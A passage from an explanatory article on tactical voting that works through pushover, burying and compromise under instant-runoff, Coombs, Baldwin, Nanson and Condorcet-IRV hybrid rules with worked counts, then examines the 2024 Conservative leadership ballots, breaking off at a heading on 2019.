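Electowiki's *Tactical voting*, an online reference on voting methods, describes pushover as useful only under rules that violate monotonicity. The reasoning about X, S and W shows why this holds with three candidates and fixed ballots. If pushover succeeds under IRV, moving the favourite back to the top of the lent ballots puts him in the final against the strong rival again, and he loses. Ranking him higher has made him lose, so every successful pushover involves a monotonicity failure.

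Not every monotonicity failure creates a pushover opportunity. A monotonicity failure is defined by comparing two sets of ballots, regardless of who cast them or what those voters wanted. A pushover opportunity also requires a group of voters who prefer the new winner and can elect him by changing their own ballots.

*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* finds that Mary Peltola would have lost Alaska's August 2022 special election if some voters had ranked her higher. An example can be calculated from the figures that Graham-Squire and McCune reconstructed. Suppose 5,164 of the 21,272 people who voted only for Sarah Palin had put Peltola first. Palin would have been eliminated by a single vote, with 53,809 to Nick Begich's 53,810, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 84,615.

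That would not have helped the voters who wanted Peltola to lose. If the 5,164 had come from people who ranked Palin first and Begich second, each would have taken a vote from Begich in the final and given it to Peltola, and she would have won by 84,615 to 82,695. Those voters could have stopped her with half as many switches by ranking Begich first, which is compromise. Palin's supporters could not have used pushover to elect Palin either, because she lost head-to-head to both of her rivals and so had no weak opponent to whom they could lend votes. The same was true of Kurt Wright, the losing finalist in Burlington.

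Stensholt (2020) writes that monotonicity failures allow "Pushover or its reverse". The reverse is to rank a candidate higher to defeat him, as in the first Alaskan calculation. Nagel (2013), in *Comments on Ornstein and Norman*, observes that voters can get this result more directly by switching their votes to the candidate they hope to elect. He considers the reverse strategy harmless because the candidate who gains is normally the Condorcet winner. He concedes that exploiting the other kind of failure, in which a losing candidate gains by being ranked lower, can prevent a Condorcet winner from being elected.

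Even that second kind of failure does not cover every pushover. Under Miller's definition, a voter may lower X but must keep the other two candidates in their true order. Miller proves that no failure of this kind can start from an electorate in which the candidates lie on a line and nobody ranks the middle one last. The electorate here meets those conditions, with S in the middle. A supporter of X who may only lower X has to put S first, which helps S. The lenders also reverse S and W, so they can put W first instead. Their tactic works, but a test of the sincere ballots for this kind of failure would find none.

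The election would meet the definition if four of X's 45 supporters truly preferred W to S, because those four could lend W their votes by swapping W and X. FairVote's illustration contains such a case if one treats its second election as the sincere one.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Andrea | Belinda | Cynthia |
| 25 | Belinda | Cynthia | Andrea |
| 26 | Cynthia | Andrea | Belinda |

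In FairVote's example, Andrea is winning until ten of Belinda's voters switch to her. Belinda then drops out by one vote, and Cynthia beats Andrea by 51 to 49. FairVote calls this far-fetched because the ten voters skip their second choice for the candidate they had liked least. It is far-fetched as a change of heart, but the reverse switch, made as a tactic, requires much less of voters. If ten of Andrea's 49 supporters swap her with Belinda on their ballots, Cynthia drops out and Andrea beats Belinda by 65 to 35. The tactic would work with any number of supporters from two to 22. FairVote's stronger objection is that these voters would need reliable information about everyone else's rankings, which applies to switches in both directions.

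### How pushover differs from compromise

Compromise and pushover voters both put someone other than their favourite first, and both tactics work by changing who drops out. A compromise voter wants the candidate he votes for to win. In the example of R, L and C, L's supporters moved to C, their second choice, and C kept their votes to the end. A pushover voter wants the weak opponent, W, to get through one round and lose the next. Under IRV his ballot stays with W in the next round, so the vote that helps W advance also makes W harder to beat.

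When a majority prefers the compromise candidate to the sincere winner, compromise requires only a minimum number of strategic voters, as it did for L's supporters. Pushover always has an upper limit as well, because some voters have to keep voting for X or he won't reach the final.

Durand encounters this coordination problem when analysing the two-round runoff. A group that wants to replace the winner has to keep him out of the second round, so it must get both its own candidate and a third one through. This is generally impossible if all the members cast the same ballot, so they have to split their votes between the two candidates in roughly the right proportions. A party can call for compromise with a single slogan, but for pushover it would have to give different supporters different instructions.

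Miller's *Monotonicity Failure in IRV Elections with Three Candidates* (2012) gives, in a footnote, the general limits on how many votes must be lent to produce a final between the favourite and the weak candidate. If the favourite has x first places, the sincere winner y and the weak candidate z, the number of lenders must lie between y − z and x − y. For X, S and W these limits are 3 and 16, the same as in the two-round runoff. Under IRV the lent votes still count for the weak candidate in the final, and the favourite must win despite them, which lowers the upper limit here to 10.

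Some compromises, however, also have an upper limit on how many voters can take part. The minority compromise from the earlier example, in which ten voters ranked Y>X>W, works if five, six or seven of them put X first. If nine or ten do so, Y falls to last place, 30 of Y's ballots go to W, and W beats X by 62 to 38. A compromise candidate whom no majority prefers to the sincere winner needs the right opponent in the final, as does a candidate relying on pushover.

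Pushover is also riskier than compromise. L's supporters were about to get R, their last choice, so a failed compromise could not leave them worse off. X's supporters are about to get S, their second choice, and they risk losing that result when they lend votes to W to help X win. If between 11 and 15 of them do so under IRV, their last choice wins. Bouton and Gratton, whose model allows for upsets in the second round, find no pushover in any equilibrium.

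The tactic also does more damage to majority rule. In a three-candidate race, pushover makes sense only if the sincere winner beats the favourite head-to-head and the favourite beats the weak candidate. If the sincere winner also beats the weak candidate, he is the Condorcet winner and pushover defeats him. Otherwise, the three form a cycle. In the example, S is the Condorcet winner, beating X by 55 to 45 and W by 74 to 26. He is vulnerable to pushover because he has only 29 first-place votes. With more than a third of all first-place votes he would be safe, by Green-Armytage's result described earlier.

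### How W's voters can respond

W's own supporters are best placed to stop the lenders. All 26 rank X last, so they have no reason to welcome help that leads to X winning. They can respond by compromising and voting for S.

Let j of them rank S first and W second. S now has 29 + j first places and W has 26 + k − j. S finishes ahead of W if 2j > k − 3. Each lender raises W by one vote relative to S, while each compromise closes the gap by two. Against four lenders, one voter is enough. Against nine, the most that X can afford under IRV, it takes four:

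| | X | S | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine lenders, no response | 36 | 29 | 35 | S out, X beats W, 51–49 |
| Nine lenders, three compromise | 36 | 32 | 32 | tie for last place |
| Nine lenders, four compromise | 36 | 33 | 31 | W out, S beats X, 55–45 |

Once W drops out, the nine lent ballots return to X and all of W's sincere supporters count for S. The final is the same as under sincere voting.

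Having more compromisers than necessary does no harm if the aim is to elect S, but whether W's supporters should want that depends on how many of X's supporters lend their votes. Under IRV, if too many do, say eleven, W wins when his own supporters vote sincerely. If five of W's supporters compromise in that case, S wins instead, and W's supporters get their second choice rather than their first.

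They face this dilemma much less often in a two-round runoff. With between four and 15 lenders, W reaches the second round but loses it to X by 60 to 40, so his supporters would not give up a victory by voting for S. If five of them do so in the first round, S wins against any number of lenders in that range. They can't wait for the first-round result to show that W has far more votes than anyone expected, because S has been eliminated by then.

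## Burying a strong rival: where it fails and where it works

X's supporters can lend votes to W to eliminate S, but under IRV every lent vote then counts against X in the final. Burying seems to avoid this drawback, because the voter keeps X first and swaps only the other two, so that a sincere X>S>W becomes X>W>S. This can help X only if lower rankings affect the count while X is still in the race.

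### Why burying fails under IRV

Under IRV, burying a strong rival S cannot help a candidate X whom the voter prefers to S. The voter's sincere ballot already ranks X above S, so moving S further down leaves the ballot unchanged from the top as far as X. While X or anyone ranked above X remains in the race, both versions of the ballot count for the same candidate, so every round has the same totals and eliminates the same candidate. The two counts can differ only after X has been eliminated. This holds however many voters bury S together, and however they rearrange the names below X. Green-Armytage gives much the same proof, and adds that the two-round runoff is also immune because its voters name only one candidate in each round and so cannot rank a rival lower.

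Burying S does not help X in the electorate from the pushover example, where 45 voters rank X>S>W, 15 S>X>W, 14 S>W>X and 26 W>S>X. If all 45 of X's supporters vote X>W>S, W still has the fewest first places and drops out, and S still beats X by 55 to 45. The lower rankings on those 45 ballots would count only if X dropped out, and then they would help W, the voters' last choice, against S, their second.

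To get W past S under IRV, some of X's supporters therefore have to rank W above X, so that their ballots count for W. As before, this is the pushover strategy, and it works only if four to nine of them use it.

### Later-no-harm and later-no-help

*Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall, 1994) distinguishes later-no-harm from later-no-help. Later-no-harm, which IRV satisfies, means that ranking more candidates at the bottom of a ballot never hurts a candidate already on it, while later-no-help means that doing so never helps one. Because of later-no-harm, Sarah Palin could not have gained anything by advising her supporters to rank nobody else.

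A rule that satisfies both later-no-harm and later-no-help is safe from burying. A voter can change X>S>W into X>W>S by deleting everything below X and then adding W and S in the new order. If the deletion turned X from a loser into a winner, restoring the deleted names would make X lose, which later-no-harm forbids. If the addition made X win, it would violate later-no-help. As Electowiki points out, one of these steps can still work if the rule has only one of the properties.

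The Borda count, a points system without elimination, shows both possibilities. With three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place nothing. On sincere ballots S has 129 points, X 105 and W 66. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (Lieberman and Jones, 2026) compares two ways to count ballots that leave off S and W. The "pessimistic" count gives unranked candidates nothing, while the "optimistic" count gives each of them the points for the next place down.

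| Ballot | Points for X | Points for S | Points for W |
|---|---|---|---|
| X>S>W | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X only, pessimistic count | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X only, optimistic count | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X>W>S | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under the pessimistic count, listing more names can only give points to X's rivals, so the method satisfies later-no-help but fails later-no-harm. Here X's supporters don't need to bury S. If 25 or more of them leave S off their ballots, he falls to 104 points or fewer and X wins.

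Under the optimistic count, S loses no points when a voter leaves him off the ballot. This version satisfies later-no-harm but fails later-no-help, because a voter can take S's point away only by listing W above him. Burying works if between 25 and 38 of X's supporters do it. With 40 or more, the points they give W make W win. Lieberman and Jones find that among rules that elect several winners by Borda points, the pessimistic count also encourages voters to shorten their ballots, while the optimistic count encourages burying.

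Not everyone values the two properties. Woodall reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett called this feature of IRV "quite unreasonable". Some rules, including IRV, always elect a member of any set of candidates whom more than half the voters rank above everyone else. A theorem in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (Woodall 1996) implies that no such rule can have both properties and also be monotonic. IRV's immunity to burying therefore comes with the monotonicity failures that pushover exploits. Plurality voting has both properties and is monotonic, but it does not always elect a member of such a set. Woodall himself preferred a new rule that sacrificed later-no-harm and gained several kinds of monotonicity.

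### The Coombs rule

Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, recommend that reformers consider the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places in each round. They call it a kind of mirror image of IRV. They prove that if all voters judge the candidates by their positions on one line and vote sincerely, the Coombs rule always elects the Condorcet winner, however many candidates stand. IRV can eliminate a centrist who has few first places, but the Coombs rule is less likely to, because hardly anyone ranks a centrist last.

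In the X, S, W electorate, S is in the middle and no sincere voter ranks him last. W has 60 last places and X has 40, so W is eliminated and S beats X. If k of X's 45 supporters instead vote X>W>S, S has k last places, W has 60 − k, and X still has 40.

| Voters who bury S | Last places: X | Last places: S | Last places: W | Out first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 40 | 0–19 | 60–41 | W | S beats X, 55–45 |
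| 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | X or W, by tie-break | S wins either way |
| 21–23 | 40 | 21–23 | 39–37 | X | S beats W, by 53–47 down to 51–49 |
| 24 | 40 | 24 | 36 | X | S and W tie, 50–50 |
| 25–39 | 40 | 25–39 | 35–21 | X | W beats S, by 51–49 up to 65–35 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | X or S, by tie-break | X beats W, 60–40, or W beats S, 66–34 |
| 41–45 | 40 | 41–45 | 19–15 | S | X beats W, 60–40 |

With 41 or more of these ballots, the plan works. X gets the weak opponent he wanted, and he gives up no first-place votes to W because the ballots all still rank him first. A minority of 45 has defeated a candidate whom the other 55 prefer to X.

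Burying S backfires in the middle rows of the table. W starts with 60 last places, 45 of them from X's supporters, and those 45 keep X in the race. As X's supporters move their last places from W to S, W becomes safe before S is in danger, which leaves X with the most. With 25 to 39 buriers, X is eliminated first, and the false rankings then elect W, the buriers' true last choice. The tactic therefore needs more than nine in ten of X's supporters.

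S's supporters can also retaliate. Suppose all 45 bury S, and six of the 15 voters who rank S>X>W put X last instead. X now has 46 last places to S's 45 and drops out. W then beats S by 71 to 29. The retaliation elects the retaliators' last choice, so it makes sense only as a threat.

Grofman and Feld concede that the Coombs rule may be worse than IRV on strategic voting. Following earlier work by Chamberlin and colleagues, they describe ranking the main rival of one's favourite lower as a more "natural" misrepresentation than the kind IRV encourages, and probably a more common one. A voter can think of putting that rival last without working out how the order of eliminations affects the result.

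Compromise, on the other hand, cannot work under this version of the Coombs rule. Green-Armytage shows that when a voter already ranks a candidate above the winner, moving that candidate higher doesn't change who is last among the remaining candidates on the ballot while the winner is still in the count, and the winner is never eliminated. Green-Armytage also notes that some versions of the rule immediately elect anyone with a majority of first places. Compromise can work under those versions, because a majority who prefer another candidate to the winner can all rank that candidate first. The burying count above would be the same under those versions, since nobody in it starts with a majority.

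### Elimination by Borda points

Two older rules use voters' full rankings to decide who drops out. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among those who remain, and repeats. Nanson's rule removes every candidate below the average Borda score in each round. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, report that the University of Melbourne used these rules from 1926 to 1982, the University of Adelaide from 1968, and the state of Michigan in the 1920s.

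Foley (2023), in *Total Vote Runoff*, revives Baldwin's rule under that name and proposes it for American elections, arguing that it uses the whole of each ranked ballot and might reduce polarisation. Foley and the economist Eric Maskin also promoted it as a small change to Alaska's system in a newspaper column described on Election Law Blog.

Both rules always elect a Condorcet winner if the ballots show one. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of his votes in all his head-to-head comparisons. For example, S gets 55 votes against X and 74 against W, for a score of 129. With n voters and m candidates, the average score is n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each of his m − 1 comparisons, so his score is above average and cannot be the lowest.

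X's supporters can hide that S is the Condorcet winner by burying him. If k of them do so, S's score falls to 129 − k and W's rises to 66 + k, while X's stays at 105. When k is at least 25, W beats S head-to-head on the ballots cast. Since X still beats W and S still beats X, the three form a cycle that does not exist in the voters' real preferences.

That alone does not remove S. Under Baldwin's rule, he must also have the lowest score, which requires 129 − k < 66 + k, or at least 32 buriers. Under Nanson's rule, he must fall below the average of 100, which requires at least 30. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) mentions a version of Nanson's rule that also removes a candidate exactly at the average, so 29 buriers would be enough.

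| Voters who bury S | IRV | Coombs | Baldwin | Nanson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | S | S | S | S |
| 24 | S | tie-break | S | S |
| 25–29 | S | W | S | S |
| 30–31 | S | W | S | X |
| 32–39 | S | W | X | X |
| 40 | S | tie-break | X | X |
| 41–45 | S | X | X | X |

In this electorate, burying is easier and safer under the two Borda rules than under the Coombs rule. X's 105 points keep him above average however his supporters rank the candidates below him, so if the attempt fails, S still wins. A favourite who started below average would not have that protection.

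Smith's proof uses a scale on which a first place is worth one point. On that scale, each burying ballot moves half a point from S to W under Baldwin's rule, a full point under the Coombs rule and no points under IRV.

Burying also needs less organisation than pushover. Narodytska and colleagues prove that if a group can elect its candidate under Nanson's rule with three candidates, it can do so with every member casting the same ballot. That ballot ranks the group's candidate first, so the group has only two ballots to try. X's supporters could all follow the same instruction, whereas a pushover campaign has to persuade some of them to vote for someone else and the rest to keep voting for him.

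### Adding a head-to-head check to IRV

A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner cannot resist burying as completely as IRV does. Woodall proved in 1996 that any such rule fails both later-no-help and later-no-harm. The proof for later-no-help uses fifteen ballots, three each of A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B and two each of A>C>B, B>A>C and C>B>A. The candidates are in identical positions, so a fair rule must declare a tie, and some tiny change in the proportions breaks it in favor of one candidate, say A. If the A>B>C voters now list only A, C beats A by 8 to 7 and B by 7 to 5, give or take the tiny change, and the rule must elect C. Listing B and C had therefore helped A.

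Some rules come close, however. Green-Armytage's *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections* describes several that use IRV's eliminations only when there is no Condorcet winner. Benham's method repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes until someone beats every remaining rival head-to-head. Tideman's alternative method first removes everyone outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it. It then removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, and repeats both steps until one candidate is left.

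Benham's and Tideman's methods usually agree, and with three candidates they always do, ties aside. They differ in one of Green-Armytage's examples, where six voters rank D>A>B>C, five rank B>C>A>D and four rank C>A>B>D. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Benham's method removes A, who has no first places, and B wins by beating both remaining candidates. Tideman's method first removes D, whose six votes go to A. It then removes C, who has only four votes, and A wins by beating B.

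*A Dodgson-Hare synthesis* (Green-Armytage, 2023) traces a related procedure to Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). In 1876 Dodgson proposed that a committee without a Condorcet winner should discard all candidates outside the Smith set and vote again until a Condorcet winner emerged.

Burying S fails under both Benham's and Tideman's methods. X's supporters can create the same false cycle, but both methods then remove the candidate with the fewest first places, which is W, with 26 to S's 29. S then beats X as before. Green-Armytage explains that, in general, burying cannot reduce the target's first places while the buriers' own candidate is in the race, so it is unlikely to work unless the target already has the fewest first places in the cycle.

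The centrist C from the compromise example is such a target. There 40 voters rank R>C>L, 35 L>C>R, 15 C>R>L and ten C>L>R. C is the Condorcet winner, so both methods elect him, whereas IRV elects R. If 15 of R's supporters vote R>L>C instead, L ties with C at 50 to 50, and C no longer beats everyone. He has only 25 first places, so he is eliminated, and R beats L by 55 to 45. Any larger number of R's supporters can do the same without risk. But if ten or more of L's supporters bury C below R, they elect R, their last choice.

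With three candidates, the most that burying a Condorcet winner can do under either method is elect the candidate IRV would have chosen from sincere ballots. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) observes that, with three candidates, IRV and a Condorcet rule disagree only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first places. Those are also the only elections in which burying him can work.

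L's supporters can still get C elected by compromising. As under IRV, only six of them need to put C first, even if all 40 of R's supporters have buried him. The head-to-head check makes this compromise unnecessary only if R's supporters rank C sincerely.

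## When the tactic backfires: too few, too many, or the wrong forecast

In the worked counts so far, a known number of voters change their ballots and everyone else votes sincerely. Real voters don't know how many others will join them, how the rest will vote, or whether their opponents will respond. A failed tactic may leave the result unchanged, or it may backfire and elect someone the tactical voters like less than the sincere winner.

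How much strategic voters risk depends on the tactic. In the compromise example, 40 voters rank R>C>L, 35 rank L>C>R, 15 rank C>R>L and 10 rank C>L>R, and L's supporters put C first to stop R. In the pushover example, 45 voters rank X>S>W, 15 rank S>X>W, 14 rank S>W>X and 26 rank W>S>X, and some of X's supporters put W first. Under IRV, these attempts can go wrong as follows.

| | L's supporters put C first | X's supporters lend votes to W |
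|---|---|---|
| Sincere winner | R, their last choice | S, their second choice |
| Too few join | R still wins | S still wins |
| Too many join | C still wins | W, their last choice, can win |
| The forecast is wrong | C can win when L would have won | W can win even if the planned number join |
| Opponents respond | R can win after all | S can win after all |

### Deserting a candidate who would have won

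L's supporters put C first because they expect L to lose the final to R. C's 25 supporters decide that final. Suppose first choices stay the same, but 16 of C's supporters prefer L and 9 prefer R, instead of 10 and 15. If everyone votes sincerely, C still drops out, but now L beats R by 51 to 49.

| L supporters who put C first | Winner if C's voters split 15 for R, 10 for L | Winner if they split 9 for R, 16 for L |
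|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | R | L |
| 5 | tie-break | tie-break |
| 6–35 | C | C |

Six deserters are enough to make L lose. C then beats R by 60 to 40 in the runoff, and L's supporters get their second choice instead of their first. They could not have foreseen this from a poll of first choices, which would show R on 40, L on 35 and C on 25 in both cases. They would have needed to know the second choices of C's supporters.

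Kurt Wright's supporters in Burlington would have taken the same kind of risk by deserting him for Andy Montroll. Wright lost the final by only 252 votes out of 8,374, so if the forecast of his defeat had been slightly wrong, they would have abandoned a candidate who was going to win.

### When other voters respond

Suppose L's supporters have the forecast right and six of them put C first, so that R has 40 first places, C 31 and L 29. R's supporters can respond with pushover. If three of them put L first, C is eliminated with 31 votes to L's 32, and R beats L by 52 to 48. Four would also be enough. But if six, seven or eight do it, they elect L, their last choice.

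L's supporters can prevent this by switching in larger numbers. Once eight of them put C first, R's supporters would need at least seven lenders to lift L above C, and R cannot lend even five votes and still beat L. Extra switchers therefore do no harm in a compromise, and they protect against a response. Pushover has no such protection, because four of W's supporters can cancel the effect of nine lenders, as in the earlier count, and adding more lenders risks electing W.

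Allies can also work against each other. Suppose six of L's supporters put C first, while the ten C>L>R voters put L first. The ten have no reason to do this under IRV, but they might do it out of habit from plurality elections. L then has 39 first places and C only 21, so C is eliminated and R beats L by 55 to 45.

### How many supporters will lend?

Under IRV, pushover elects X if between four and nine of his 45 supporters lend their votes. Suppose a campaign asks for lenders and each supporter decides independently, with probability p = 6.5/45, or about one in seven. The expected number of lenders is 6.5, the middle of the range. The probability of exactly k lenders is

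$$P(k)=\binom{45}{k}p^k(1-p)^{45-k}.$$

The terms from four to nine add up to an 80 per cent chance of success. W wins outright about 5 per cent of the time, or nearly 8 per cent if a coin toss settles ties. The odds worsen quickly if the campaign misjudges how willing its supporters are.

| Expected number of lenders | X wins | S wins | W wins | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 41% | 36% | under 1% | 23% |
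| 6.5 | 80% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 13 | 12% | 13% | 59% | 16% |

If supporters are half as willing to follow the plan as the campaign expects, it often fails but almost never elects W. If they are twice as willing as expected, W becomes the most likely winner.

In a large electorate, chance variation matters little. With the same proportions and 100,000 voters, X would have 45,000 supporters. An average of 6,500 would lend their votes, with a standard deviation of about 75, and the plan would work with any number from 3,001 to 9,999. The campaign would still have to guess p, because the plan works only if more than one in 15 of X's supporters respond, but fewer than two in nine.

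The campaign also has to estimate the limits, which are 3 and 10 per cent of the whole electorate. If it aims for the middle, it has 3.5 points to spare on each side. The lower limit is S's lead over W in first places, and the upper limit is half of X's lead over W in a final. In a simple random sample of 1,000 voters, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 points for the upper limit and 4.6 points for the lower, so one poll of that size could not even establish that W is behind S.

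If X's true support against W is 56 per cent instead of 60, seven lenders elect W by 51 to 49, although seven seemed safe. Polls can miss by more than sampling error, because the people who answer may differ from those who vote. One of the July polls in Alaska was off by 2.9 points on the gap between Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, about the size of S's whole lead over W.

### Safe and unsafe strategic votes

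In *Non-dictatorial Social Choice Rules Are Safely Manipulable*, Slinko and White develop a theory of strategic voting when voters don't know how many others will join in. They imagine a public figure who calls on supporters to cast a particular ballot. The call reaches everyone, but some supporters ignore it, perhaps because they think strategic voting is wrong. Slinko and White consider strategic voting only among voters who share one true ranking, and assume that all other voters are sincere.

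Like-minded voters have an incentive to cast a false ballot if some number of them could get a better result by casting it together. The ballot is safe if it would never give them a worse result than sincere voting, however many of them cast it. Slinko and White call it overshooting when a smaller group would gain but a larger one would get a worse result, and undershooting when a larger group would gain but a smaller one would get a worse result.

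One kind of safe vote is an "escape", in which the sincere winner is already the voter's last choice, so nothing anyone does can make the result worse for that voter. With three candidates, compromise is always an escape, because a voter who prefers both his favourite and the compromise candidate to the winner must rank the winner last.

A safe strategic vote can still fail because too few people cast it. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) gives the example of Americans in 2000 who preferred Ralph Nader to Al Gore and Gore to George W. Bush. Voting for Gore was safe for them, but too few did so. Nader received 97,488 votes in Florida, which Bush won by 537.

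With four candidates, the sincere winner isn't necessarily last on the ballot, and compromise can be unsafe. The following electorate, counted under IRV, is an example.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | F | G | H | J |
| 18 | G | H | J | F |
| 20 | H | J | G | F |
| 28 | J | H | G | F |

If everyone votes sincerely, G drops out first, then J, and H beats F by 66 to 34. H is only the third choice of F's supporters, and a majority, 52 voters, prefers G to H. F's supporters therefore have good reason to put G first.

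| F supporters who put G first | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | H |
| 2 | H or J, by tie-break |
| 3–7 | J |
| 8 | G or J, by tie-break |
| 9–34 | G |

If three to seven voters switch, G overtakes H, who drops out and leaves his 20 votes to J. But G is still behind F and drops out next, and J beats F by 66 to 34. F's supporters get their last choice instead of their third because too few of them compromised. If nine or more switch, F drops out before G, and G beats J by 52 to 48.

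Slinko and White note that undershooting cannot happen with three candidates under rules that simply add up points. It can happen under elimination rules, as the failed attempt to bury S under the Coombs rule showed.

Pushover is unsafe for X's supporters because their last choice wins if 11 to 15 of them lend their votes. It would be safe if they ranked X>W>S, because their last choice would then be S, the sincere winner. It is also safe for Andrea's supporters in FairVote's example, who lend votes to Belinda, their second choice, to defeat Cynthia, their last.

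Even with a second vote, the tactic can backfire if too many voters use it. Slinko and White describe a two-round runoff with 23 voters, in which four rank A>B>C, six A>C>B, seven B>A>C and six C>B>A. If everyone votes sincerely, A and B advance, and B wins by 13 to 10. If two of the four A>B>C voters vote for C, B drops out and A beats C by 17 to 6. If all four do, A drops out instead. All four can vote for B in the second round, but A's six other supporters prefer C, who wins by 12 to 11.

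Slinko and White also prove that, under the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule has some electorate in which a single voter can gain by casting a safe strategic vote, so the risk of miscoordination cannot prevent strategic voting in every election. Their definition of safety does not account for opponents who respond, or for two leaders who issue different calls. In one of their examples, two like-minded voters each have the same two safe ballots. They get their first choice if they cast the same one, but their last choice if they don't.

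Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, use a stricter test: a false ballot is safe only if it can never hurt the voter, no matter how the voters whose ballots he does not know vote. Under plurality voting with n voters, a voter must know more than n/2 of the other ballots before any false ballot can be safe. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, shows that a voter needs far less information under some rules that offer few opportunities for manipulation. If a default option wins unless everyone names the same alternative, knowing one other ballot can be enough.

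Neither analysis covers IRV, but similar reasoning applies to the compromise example. Suppose one of L's supporters knows that 51 of the 100 ballots rank R above L, and that 34 of those rank R first. R is certain to reach the final and would beat L there. L therefore cannot win, whatever the other ballots contain, so this voter cannot prevent an L victory by putting C first.

### The Conservative leadership ballots of 2024

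Britain's Conservative Party chooses its leader in two stages. Its MPs hold an exhaustive ballot until two candidates remain, and party members then choose between them. After its defeat in the 2024 general election, the party had only 121 MPs, so a handful of them could decide who reached the members' vote. *Backing Badenoch* (Jeffery, Roe-Crines and Heppell, 2025) gives the results.

| | 4 September | 10 September | 8 October | 9 October |
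|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemi Badenoch | 22 | 28 | 30 | 42 |
| Robert Jenrick | 28 | 33 | 31 | 41 |
| James Cleverly | 21 | 21 | 39 | 37 |
| Tom Tugendhat | 17 | 21 | 20 | out |
| Mel Stride | 16 | 16 | out | out |
| Priti Patel | 14 | out | out | out |
| Votes cast | 118 | 119 | 120 | 120 |

After the third ballot Cleverly led by eight votes. Commentators placed him and Tugendhat in the centre of the party and the other two on its right, so they expected him to gain most from Tugendhat's elimination. The Irish Times' *James Cleverly seizes lead in race to be next Tory leader* said 40 votes guaranteed a place in the final two and reported that his seemed secure. With 120 votes cast, the guarantee required 41, since 40 could still mean a three-way tie. Cleverly was two votes short of that. The next day he lost two votes and was eliminated. The party's members elected Badenoch by 53,806 votes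 to 41,388.

The most widely repeated explanation is that some of Cleverly's supporters lent votes to Jenrick. Craig (2024), in *Did 'rogue' voting and botched plot by MPs cost Cleverly's shock loss*, reports senior Conservative MPs saying that these supporters were trying to knock Badenoch out. The motive is plausible because Jenrick looked the easier opponent. Jeffery and colleagues cite a survey of party members, taken after the October conference, that had Badenoch on 32 per cent, Cleverly on 25 and Jenrick on 19. Cleverly's campaign denied coordinating any vote lending. Maddox and Cooke (2024), in *‘Cock up not conspiracy!’*, report campaign insiders saying that supporters kept asking how to vote and were always told "for James". The campaign sent Stride to stop the tactical voting, apparently too late.

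Craig also reports a claim that at least five of the 39 MPs who voted for Cleverly in the third ballot did so to make him look safe, and always meant to switch to Badenoch in the fourth.

Jenrick's team claims the credit. They told Maddox (2024), in *How Jenrick’s team tricked five Cleverly supporters*, that they had asked Cleverly supporters who disliked Badenoch to lend Jenrick their votes, assuring them that Cleverly was going through anyway. They say five did so. Without those five votes, Jenrick would have had 36 and been eliminated. The team also admitted that two of Jenrick's own supporters had lent votes to another candidate in the third ballot.

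The published totals fit several accounts. The table below takes the simplest form of each, assuming that the same 120 MPs voted both times and that nobody else changed sides, and shows how Tugendhat's 20 votes would have had to divide.

| Account | To Badenoch | To Jenrick | To Cleverly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Cleverly supporters sincerely changed their minds and chose Jenrick | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Five Cleverly supporters lent votes to Jenrick | 12 | 5 | 3 |
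| Five Badenoch supporters had lent votes to Cleverly the day before | 7 | 10 | 3 |

The totals also cannot show whether the five MPs in the second row acted on their own or because Jenrick's team urged them to.

Cowan (2024), in *Surprising Conservative leadership vote shows that voting systems matter*, for the Electoral Reform Society, finds evidence of tactical voting in the centrist candidates' combined vote, which was 54, 58 and 59 in the first three ballots, then fell to 37 in the fourth. This inference assumes that Tugendhat's supporters would otherwise have moved to Cleverly. But Jeffery, in *Conservative leadership contest*, finds that MPs from the party's moderate "one nation" groups made up half of Badenoch's declared supporters in the fourth ballot, 39 per cent of Jenrick's and only 33 per cent of Cleverly's. Many of Tugendhat's supporters may therefore have sincerely preferred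 Badenoch or Jenrick. Jeffery nevertheless attributes Cleverly's defeat to uncoordinated tactical voting. In a later article, Jeffery and colleagues are more careful, saying only that any lending of votes seemed uncoordinated and badly thought through.

The ballot was secret, so nobody can settle the matter from the records. Jeffery and colleagues found public declarations from 73 MPs for the third ballot and 65 for the fourth. Cleverly's declared supporters rose from 16 to 18 while his vote fell from 39 to 37. More than half of his voters never declared, and a declaration doesn't prove how an MP voted.

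No number of votes lent to Jenrick could have eliminated Badenoch. She received 42 votes, leaving 78 for Jenrick and Cleverly, too few for both to finish ahead of her. Anyone who lent Jenrick a vote to eliminate her had underestimated her support. Lending could, however, eliminate Cleverly. One insider told Maddox and Cooke that two more MPs would have saved him, but two votes moving back from Jenrick would only have tied them at 39, and Cleverly needed three to go through.

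Cowan suggests that MPs could choose the final pair with a single ranked ballot, but goes too far in saying that this would remove the temptation to lend votes. Lenders could still rank Jenrick first to keep him ahead of Badenoch, though they would have to do it without knowing from a previous day's tally that Cleverly was safe.

### The allegations of 2019

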